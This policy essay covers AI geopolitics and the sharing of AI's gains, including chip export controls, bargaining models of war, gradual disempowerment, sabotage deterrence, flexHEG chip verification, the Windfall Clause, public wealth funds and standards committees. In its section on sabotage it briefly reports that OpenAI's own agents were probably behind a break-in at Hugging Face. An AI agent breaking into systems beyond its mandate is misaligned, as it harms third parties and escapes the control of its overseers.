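The chip controls on China are a much longer test of this kind of pressure. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slower chips that fell just within the limits. The Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of chip-making machines. The United States has since loosened some of its controls. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

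China has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. Its largest technology firms also spend about a seventh as much as their American rivals, so lower spending could explain much of the gap even without export controls. But Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy the best chips freely, so the effects of spending and export controls are hard to separate.

Chip export controls seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are, since Chinese developers are still only months behind. The limit on quantity might matter most in a takeoff.

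The controls have also pushed China towards substitutes. Chinese companies buy more AI chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, and in 2025 Beijing told firms to stop buying some Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed, presumably to build up its own industry. The Associated Press reports that China has been closing the gap in chip-making but still trails the leaders. China has not been able to replace TSMC and ASML in four years, so the pressure has lasted, but China has made no large concession.

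American controls on encryption failed much sooner. In the 1990s, companies could sell strong encryption at home, but the versions they exported generally had to use keys of only 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys (2⁴⁰), and a computer can try them all. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours with about 250 machines.

Foreigners did not have to accept the weakened encryption that American companies were allowed to export. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and its supporters later exported the source code legally by printing it as a book. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The export controls reduced American companies' sales without keeping strong encryption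 from anyone determined to get it, and in January 2000 the US government removed most of the restrictions.

Advanced chips are harder to replace than encryption software was, because making them requires a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars and machines from a single supplier. A good programmer could write encryption software from published mathematics, and anyone could copy the result.

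Like a chip, a closed model such as Fable 5 cannot be reproduced from a book, because nobody can copy its weights that way, so its owner can cut off a customer immediately. But as with encryption, if other developers sell or give away something nearly as good, the customer can switch within days, as many users of Fable 5 presumably did in June. The pressure would be much greater if the leader's model were years ahead of every substitute.

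## Why a deal to share the gains may not hold

When the United States cuts off a country's access to AI models, American companies lose sales and the other country loses the technology. Both would do better to agree at once on the terms the dispute would eventually produce. The same is true of strikes, sabotage and wars, so it is puzzling that they happen.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with two states that must divide $100. Either can start a fight instead of bargaining, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The more a fight costs, the wider the range of splits that both prefer to fighting.

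Fearon gives two main reasons why states may still fight. The first is that they disagree about who would win. If both feel sure of victory, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. They could share what they know, but each has reasons to bluff or to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they would have dismissed a boast and the details would have revealed Japan's plans. A developer that keeps its best model in-house creates a similar problem, because rival governments have to guess how good the model is.

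The second reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a fight even when both sides have complete information. It also explains conflicts over prizes that seem impossible to divide, such as being the only country with superintelligence. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that the two sides could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. But nothing forces the loser to accept the result.

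### When one side is getting stronger

Suppose one state is stronger now but expects a rival to overtake it through AI. There are two periods, each with a prize worth 1, and whoever wins a conflict takes the prizes from then on. The declining state would win with probability p₁ now and p₂ later. It loses c if there is a conflict, and it values the later prize at d times the present one. Conflict here could mean sabotage or economic coercion as well as war.

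If the declining state acts now, it can expect p₁(1 + d) − c. If it waits, the most its rival can give it today is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rival will give it only what it could get by fighting then, p₂ − c. It therefore acts now if

p₁(1 + d) − c > 1 + d(p₂ − c).

If p₁ is 0.7, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1, acting now is worth 1.23. If the state's chances (p₂) will fall only to 0.5, waiting is worth 1.36, so it waits. If they will fall to 0.1, waiting is worth 1.00, so it acts. The decision changes when p₂ is about 0.36.

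Even when p₂ is 0.1, a deal could suit both sides. If the rival gave up today's prize and 26 percent of tomorrow's, the declining state would do as well as by acting now, and the rival would do better than in a conflict it would probably lose. But tomorrow the declining state could not enforce its 26 percent, because the 0.1 it would win on average from a fight would only equal its losses from fighting. Both sides can see this today, so the declining state cannot rely on the rival's promise.

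Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had good reason to push harder there once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

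The speed of the change matters as much as its size. In Powell's version of the model, the two sides bargain repeatedly and care a great deal about the future, and fighting destroys a share w of everything at stake. The declining side is sure to fight if its chances of winning are about to fall by more than

w / (1 − w).

If fighting destroys a fifth of the value, the threshold for a fight is a 25-percentage-point shift in power within one year. A 40-point shift spread evenly over eight years need not cause a fight, because the sides can adjust their deal each year as power moves by 5 points. The same shift in one year would cause one. Fast AI progress is therefore dangerous to agreements even if everyone knows where it will end, and a takeoff would be the worst case.

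If fighting destroys half of the value or more, no shift in power is large enough to make fighting worthwhile. That is somewhat reassuring if nuclear war is the only way to act, but sabotage may destroy much less. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Powell describes the expense of staying strong as another motive for acting early. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A government that has to match a rival's spending on data centres every year might likewise decide that one act of sabotage is cheaper.

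### Workers who can no longer stop production

The same problem arises within countries. Powell shows that it occurs in the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's models of coups and democratic transitions. In their account, an elite facing a revolt can promise to share its wealth, but it may change its mind once the crowd goes home. The elite can make the promise more believable by giving people the vote, because they will still have it after the crowd has gone.

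Suppose an economy produces 100 and its workers can halt 60 percent of production. The workers can extract up to 60, because the owners would lose 60 in a strike. Suppose the two sides agree that the workers get 40. The owners keep the agreement because it leaves them with 60, whereas breaking it would lead to a strike that leaves them with 40.

Now automation reduces the share that workers can halt to 10 percent. If the owners stop paying and the workers strike, the owners still have 90 percent, so the workers can extract at most 10 percent. The strike threat is no longer enough to enforce the old agreement, though the owners may keep paying out of decency, habit or fear of the voters.

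Workers who expect this have a reason to act while they can still stop production, and to ask for something other than money. The dockworkers who won a ban on fully automated port equipment kept their ability to strike effectively, which also protects their future wages. If they had accepted automation in return for a larger cash payment, they would have depended on goodwill afterwards.

### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

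*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument from wages to nearly everything that makes institutions serve people. Voters and consumers influence governments and companies deliberately, but governments and companies also need people to do the work, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. Labour receives about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent.

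A government needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. It needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. It also needs officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply a harsh rule. If AI replaced all of these people, a government would lose much less by neglecting or mistreating its citizens.

People could gradually lose influence without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power. A company that keeps humans in charge of decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps them in charge may fear falling behind a rival state. These losses of influence can reinforce each other, because companies that gain economic power can use it to influence the laws that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose influence,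 from one in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the danger to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue has little financial reason to build schools, and the same would be true of any government that got most of its revenue from AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

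Drago and Laine's own examples show that the curse is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat to their power. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that threat, and that a ruler who has bought people off can always return to repression.

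### Votes, courts, customers and allies

The best reason to doubt these predictions is that people in democracies can vote. Norway's government gets a large share of its revenue from oil, yet Norwegians have benefited enormously because they had a stable democracy and a competent bureaucracy before the country found oil. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, even though few pensioners could halt production, partly because they vote in large numbers.

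These examples are encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions. They are weaker evidence about a fully automated economy, because Norway still needs citizens to staff its army and tax office, and pensions are popular with workers who expect to retire. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, but think few countries have them.

Courts can also protect people who have no economic leverage. Owners need courts to enforce contracts with each other, so they have a reason to keep the courts working. But a legislature could preserve property rights for shareholders while cutting benefits for everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues add that the law may become too complicated for people to use without AI if AI drafts and interprets it.

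Another objection is that companies need customers, and people without an income can't buy anything. This gives companies as a group a reason to want people to have money, but it gives any one company little reason to pay wages it could avoid. If a firm pays an unnecessary worker $100 and she spends $5 of it on the firm's products, the firm loses at least $95. Drago and Laine also expect companies and governments to trade more with each other, in land, energy and computing power, so they would need ordinary consumers less.

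Elites also need allies. A president needs generals and party officials, and rival politicians may compete for popular support even when the public can't strike. This protects people outside the elite only while the elite is divided and its members need them. In a model of two domestic factions, Powell assumes that the one in power gives the other just enough to prevent a coup or civil war. It would have no such reason to give anything to a group that can't threaten either faction.

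*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and finds that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. That assumption is questionable, because mass unemployment might bring strikes, bans or a collapse in investment long before AI could replace soldiers and judges. People will also keep some leverage as long as data centres need human builders and technicians. The argument is strong if AI can replace nearly all human work, including policing and war, but a slow and uneven transition would leave much more time to strengthen other protections.

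### Deterrence by sabotage

States can use threats to try to prevent a dangerous shift in power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would not make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the great powers.

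The bargaining model supports the first half of the argument, since a declining state has a reason to act before it is too late. The replies mostly concern detection, timing and escalation.

A bid for dominance is hard to detect because it may look like ordinary business. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not a better training method. Suppose a rival makes a dangerous bid in 5 percent of years, and an intelligence agency detects 80 percent of such bids but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. About seven in ten of its alarms will then be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage projects that posed no special danger, which would give its rival less reason to show restraint.

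The victim may also misread what happened. Even OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in. In a crisis between governments, officials might have to decide whether a training run failed because of an accident, sabotage or an AI system that nobody had told to attack.

Timing an attack on an AI project is also difficult. An early attack may only delay the project, because the developer can repair the damage and start again, perhaps underground. If the attacker waits, the developer may have already copied the model elsewhere or used it to improve its defences, and the attack may fail. No obvious event separates acceptable progress from a bid for dominance, and in a takeoff the time between "too early" and "too late" might be a few weeks.

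Escalation is the most serious objection. Here a country would have to strike first against a nuclear-armed rival that had attacked nobody, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after a nuclear attack. The danger of retaliation raises the cost of acting. In the worked example, the declining state would no longer act if that cost rose from 0.1 to more than 0.33. A threat to bomb data centres is therefore less credible than a threat to disrupt them quietly, though quiet disruption is also less likely to stop a determined government.

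Even an unreliable threat of sabotage may encourage caution, but sabotage can at best keep a rival from racing ahead. It gives neither side a reason to share what AI produces. Governments that expect sabotage will also want to hide their data centres, which makes agreements harder to check.

### What could make promises hold

Shared ownership is more secure than a yearly promise to pay. A foreign fund that holds shares in an AI company doesn't have to renegotiate its claim whenever the company becomes more powerful. But the claim still depends on the courts and government of the country where the company is based. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, even though Russia owned them. Physical assets held by the weaker party give it more security. The follower could seize data centres that the leader had put in its territory if the leader broke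 its word. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from giving away some of its new strength in this way, since that may save it from attack.

Payment in advance also helps. In the worked example, the declining state would wait if its rival could give it 0.23 today on top of today's prize. The rival might borrow the money or hand over assets. Paying in advance would be much harder in a takeoff if the expected gains were many times larger than anything the leader owned beforehand.

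The two sides can exchange concessions in stages, so that a side that cheats loses the benefits still to come. This works best if each stage changes the balance of power only slightly. A transfer of chips could meet that condition, but a model that suddenly made one side's cyber defences useless might not. The last stage is also risky because a cheater then has no later benefits to lose.

Verification mainly addresses hidden information. In the example with p₂ = 0.1, the declining state already knows its rival will break the promise, so an inspector would tell it nothing new. Verification can still prevent conflict if it reveals a breach while the other side is strong enough to respond, or if it reassures a nervous government that no breach has happened. A treaty that lets members leave at short notice may weaken this protection.

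Hardware could make some breaches of a deal impossible. In a proposed system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, a small security processor would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and enforce rules about what the chip may do later. Two countries could then agree to limit certain kinds of training without relying entirely on each other's word.

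The two countries would still have to trust the processor. In *Part III* of a report series commissioned by Britain's research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss the fear that one country might hide a backdoor in the design. They suggest developing the processor jointly, or fitting the chip with two processors made by rival blocs and shutting it down if their outputs disagree. They also propose inspecting factories and testing a random sample of finished devices in detail.

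If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Sampling therefore protects better against a large secret training run than against theft, since Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. They propose several other checks alongside sampling.

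A country could also train a forbidden model on older chips that lack the processor. Chip sales are growing so fast that, if every new chip had the processor, the older chips would matter much less within a few years. But if a takeoff happened before then, there would probably still be plenty of older chips to run it on. Aarne and Petrie also assume that countries can punish the violations they detect, which is again difficult if the violator is already much stronger.

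FlexHEGs would control only what chips do, so they can't make a government share AI profits with its workers or a poorer country. In principle, they could support a deal to share computing power instead of profits, if the chips were built so that their owner could not cut off the other party's share.

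## Schemes for sharing the gains

Proposals for sharing AI's gains differ in what would be shared and who would have to share it. Some rely on a company's promise, and others on a law or an agreement between governments.

| Benefit | Through a company's promise | Through a law or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Windfall Clause | Taxes on AI profits, foreign aid |
| Ownership | Shares donated to a public fund | Compulsory transfer of shares |
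| Models and computing power | Lower prices in poor countries | Subsidised cloud computing |
| Capacity to build AI | Company training programmes | A UN fund, South Korea's Global AI Hub |

### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, measure profits against world output, so that inflation and ordinary growth don't trigger the payment. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets:

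| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company's profit equals 3 percent of world output. It pays nothing on the first 0.1 percent, 1 percent on the next 0.9, and 20 percent on the remaining 2:

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.409 percent of world output.

If world output is $120 trillion, the company earns $3.6 trillion and pays $491 billion, or 13.6 percent of its profit. No company earns nearly that much today. Alphabet, Google's parent, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, just above the lowest threshold, so it would owe a little over $100 million.

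The promise costs a company little only while the windfall is distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted for the delay and the low odds, they put the expected cost at about $650 million, or 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (The 10 percent discount rate they state gives nearly $1 billion, which is still small.) By the same method, the expected cost to a company that saw a 10 percent chance of such profits within ten years would be about $190 billion.

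The low expected cost also matters legally. American directors must act in the company's interest, but courts usually defer to them on donations and judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay when granted and later earned him more than $5 billion. A leading AI company that signed the clause now would have a weaker defence.

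### Enforcing the promise

A company that owed $491 billion a year could spend $100 billion getting out of the clause and still save money. It might also be able to reduce the payment without breaking the contract, by splitting into three equal companies. Each would earn 1 percent of world output and owe 0.009 percent of it. Together they would pay 0.027 percent instead of 0.409 percent, a saving of more than nine-tenths.

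Drafters could close that loophole by counting related companies together, but it would be harder to stop a company from selling its best model to a foreign firm that has not signed.

Moving the headquarters abroad would not in itself cancel the contract, but somebody must be able to sue to enforce it. Humanity as a whole can't, so the clause would need a trust or similar body with a legal right to the money. Whether courts would uphold such an arrangement is still unsettled. *England & Wales & Windfalls* was part of a series on the clause's legal viability in seven common-law jurisdictions, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

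OpenAI tried something similar. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI planned to abandon this model to attract investors. It did so in October 2025, before it had made any profit to share. The non-profit instead received about a quarter of the company, which may become worth a great deal. Still, the episode suggests that a company can renegotiate such a promise when it needs capital.

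### Who would spend the money?

Dividing $491 billion equally among everyone alive would give each person about $60. Dividing it among only the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty would give each of them about $700. Whoever chose between these options would control more than twice as much money as all rich countries gave in official aid in 2024.

O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the developers who sign. They leave the choice of distributor to later research. Being acceptable to developers could easily conflict with the other conditions, since a developer may prefer a distributor that rarely criticises it.

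They also accept that taxation might be better overall. But campaigners for the clause need to persuade only individual companies, not a political majority, and the money can go abroad. Elected governments have a better claim to decide how to spend a windfall, though they would probably spend most of it on their own voters.

### Public wealth funds and taxes

The American proposals of 2026 would pay Americans. In April, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). AI companies would help start the fund, which would invest for the long term and pay dividends to citizens, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. OpenAI also called for taxes on robots, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

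Alaska already has a fund of this kind, built from oil revenue. It holds $91 billion and has paid residents since 1982, including $1,200 each in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would go much further, requiring companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue to hand over half their shares to a fund as a one-time tax. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* puts the fund's value at an estimated $7 trillion. A 5 percent annual dividend would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

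But companies that make losses or reinvest all their profits pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares every year to raise the $350 billion. The bill would also give the government votes and board seats, and companies might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, holds at most 10 percent of any listed company.

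Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. A tax on profits would raise little while the leading developers make little or no profit, but a public fund that owned shares would gain as soon as investors expected profits and lose if those expectations fell. The US government bought its 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The stake was worth $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion by October, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

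Still, Dennis and colleagues point out that a public investment in AI shares would act partly as insurance, because the shares would probably rise in value along with the economic disruption AI causes. If AI disappointed investors, the shares would fall, but fewer people would need the money.

The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies without congressional approval, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The administration has made little progress on the sovereign wealth fund that Trump proposed in February 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to use any AI shares for children's savings accounts, while Lutnick prefers a fund. Trump has discussed stakes with AI companies, but nobody had released details by July, according to Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

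Economists on the left and right warn that a government running a deficit would have to borrow to invest, according to the British magazine Prospect. That is a good objection to buying shares, but it doesn't apply if companies donate them or hand them over as tax. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS that a government shareholder is like a referee with a stake in one of the teams. For example, a government that paid every citizen $1,000 a year from AI shares might well hesitate to pass a safety rule that lowered their price.

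Relocation is a bigger problem for taxes than for the Windfall Clause, because companies can report profits in low-tax countries. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

### Sharing between countries

Dennis and colleagues compare three ways to share AI's benefits internationally: giving countries the resources to develop AI, access to finished systems, or money. They describe both selfish and generous reasons for frontier states to share. For example, access could win customers for American companies or persuade other governments to accept safety rules.

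Price is one barrier to access. At the start of 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 a month. That was 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. But prices were falling fast, and if that continues, the market may remove much of this barrier without a special scheme.

The effect on rivalry depends on what the leader in AI shares. If it promises a rival money, the rival has less to lose by staying out of a risky race. If it shares technology, the rival may get close enough to the lead to think it can win. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest combining benefit sharing with checks on how countries develop AI.

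The record on foreign aid is discouraging. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. Funding for AI has also been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI programmes in Africa. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) concludes that systematic mechanisms for sharing AI's benefits are still lacking.

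The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and the secretary-general has reported on voluntary ways to fund it, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI fund with a $3 billion target. The target is less than half a percent of what the largest American technology firms expected to spend on computing clusters that year. Governments can return to the subject at the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

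South Korea has made the most concrete recent offer. In May 2026 it announced plans for a Global AI Hub with nine international organisations, including the World Health Organization and the UN's refugee and children's agencies, and five development banks. The hub would help developing countries adopt AI, share data and models, and train officials, according to 머니투데이's *"AI로 난제 해결" 정부, 9개 국제기구와 '글로벌 AI 허브' 공동성명* (2026). President Lee Jae-myung presented the idea to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, according to 최's *李대통령, UN총회서 '건설적 기여국 연대' 제안…“글로벌 AI허브 조성”* (2026).

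The hub's preparation committee had first met only the day before, and the government had not chosen a site, according to The Korea Times' *PM vows to make seamless preparations to launch Global AI Hub* (2026). By the end of June the government had secured 500 million won (about $350,000), all of it for choosing the site, according to 박's *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화* (2026). A related project is further along. The World Bank and South Korea opened a digital knowledge centre near Seoul in December 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance Minister eyes Korea as UN AI hub*.

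### Mining the deep seabed

Governments have tried to share the gains from a new technology before. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared the minerals of the international seabed the common heritage of mankind. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. An international authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining business, called the Enterprise. The authority could also require companies to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms, and member states had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine.

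The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign. They objected to the forced sale of technology, the limits on production, and how the authority would make decisions. Without them, the authority had neither the technology nor much of the money it needed.

In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed mining rules, dropping the forced sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. Most industrial countries then joined the convention, though the United States never did. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law, outside the convention.

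The states with the technology got these changes before anyone had mined the international seabed commercially, so an early agreement on AI could also collapse before there were any profits to share. But the rule reserving one site in two survived, perhaps because it was less of a burden on companies than handing over their technology.

### Paying to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol was far more successful. In 1987 governments agreed to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer, many of them used in refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first, because substitutes were expensive and rich countries had caused most of the damage.

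In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory had to spend $3 million on equipment it would not otherwise have needed, the fund could cover it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and the world has stopped making almost all of the chemicals covered by the original agreement.

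Rich countries paid because they needed China and India not to make hundreds of millions of refrigerators with the old chemicals. Those refrigerators would have harmed people everywhere. The protocol also restricted trade with non-members, which made staying out less attractive.

A similar AI fund could pay countries to inspect data centres or stop chip smuggling. Frontier states would have less reason to pay countries that have little computing power and few ways to endanger anyone. Those countries may need the money most, but frontier states would be giving it to them mainly out of generosity.

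### Virus samples for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 influenza virus to the WHO's laboratories. Companies could use the samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia might not be able to afford. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus, so Indonesia had something to bargain with.

The WHO's members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza in 2011. Under it, countries share flu virus samples, and vaccine makers that want the samples sign contracts with the WHO. A maker can promise, for example, to donate at least 10 percent of its output in a pandemic, or to reserve that much at affordable prices. Companies also contribute $28 million a year towards surveillance and preparation.

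This resembles the Windfall Clause, because companies commit before they know whether they will have to deliver. It has the advantage that companies need new samples as the virus changes, though that may not last, because some modern vaccine methods need only the virus's genetic sequence, which scientists often publish online.

No influenza pandemic has tested the contracts yet, and a government might stop a company from keeping its promise. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine to Australia. The American order of June 2026 likewise overrode Anthropic's commitments to its foreign customers. A company's promise to share AI is therefore more reliable if its government has made the same promise.

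### Sharing capability or sharing money

Enabling other countries to build advanced AI could spread its dangers along with its benefits. Dennis and colleagues mention a possible AI agreement modelled on Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its risks. Sharing nuclear technology can go wrong, as it did in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

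A frontier state can reduce this risk by keeping the models and chips at home and offering access through the cloud. The recipient then depends on a supplier that can cut it off at any time.

Money is much safer to share, and people can spend it on whatever they need. But even if the payments never stop, the recipient doesn't learn to build or evaluate AI and still has to buy it from someone else.

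Recipients are most independent when the giver can't take the benefit back. Being unable to take it back is a serious problem if the benefit is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if it is a fibre-optic cable or a nurse's training. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting now with digital infrastructure and AI applications for development.

This would help a good deal at the present pace, because countries with better connections and skills could use open-weight models. In a takeoff, those models might fall far behind, and governments would have to decide whether to share systems that were much more useful and perhaps much more dangerous.

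## How technical standards are written and who has weight

Before a government shares an AI system, buys one or lets hospitals use one, somebody has to decide what counts as accurate, fair or safe. Governments often leave the details to technical standards written by committees of experts, many of whom work for companies that will have to follow those standards.

The main international committee for AI standards is Subcommittee 42 (SC 42). It is part of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies represent their countries on SC 42. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* counts 51 participating members and 26 observers in November 2025. By then the committee had published or started 82 AI standards.

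### How SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. A bank that uses AI to approve loans, for example, has to write a policy, put someone in charge, assess the risks to customers, and keep checking that its procedures work. An outside auditor can then certify the bank. Anthropic received a certificate in January 2025. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, but not that any particular model is safe.

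A standard like this normally goes through six steps:

1. Proposal. A national body, the committee's secretariat or certain partner organisations can propose a standard, so a company has to persuade one of them. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must agree, and at least five must promise to supply experts. Supporters of a new management standard must also show that there is a need for it.
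2. Drafting. A working group of experts writes the text, and a project editor keeps the master copy.
3. Comments. National bodies go through the draft line by line and suggest new wording. The working group accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion. This can take several rounds.
4. Enquiry. All national bodies may vote on the draft and send more comments.
5. Approval. National bodies vote yes or no on the final text. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
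6. Publication.

In ISO and IEC, a draft is supposed to reach the enquiry vote only after consensus. Consensus means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text, even if some members dislike it.

Each country has one vote at the enquiry stage, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. To pass, a draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions don't count. If 42 participating members vote yes or no, and nobody else does, 28 yes votes would meet the two-thirds rule, but the other 14 votes would be a third of the total, so the draft would fail. It needs 32 yes votes, which means that 11 countries can block it.

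ISO/IEC (2026) kept these steps when it replaced the two organisations' separate procedures, and those of JTC 1, with their first common rulebook. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) scheduled the rulebook to take effect on 5 October.

Writing a standard usually takes eighteen months to three years, or longer, according to *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023). SC 42 started work on ISO/IEC 42001 around 2020, when GPT-3 was new, and published it nine months after the release of GPT-4.

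### Who has weight inside the committee

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs SC 42's secretariat, which circulates documents, organises ballots and keeps the timetable. The secretariat is supposed to be neutral, but it learns of problems early and can do a lot to keep a project moving.

Wael Diab's term as chair runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO. A chair helps decide whether the committee has reached consensus, and so whether an objection is serious enough to hold up a draft. ISO requires chairs to set aside their national positions. A list of posts by country can be misleading, because when Diab became chair in 2018 he worked for the Chinese company Huawei, while the US standards body ANSI ran the secretariat.

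Editors and early drafters probably influence the text more than the secretariat does. Sheehan and Feldgoise note that the people who write early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final standard. If the first draft defines "risk" as risk to the organisation, anyone who wants it to cover risk to the public has to reopen the definition and then every clause that depends on it.

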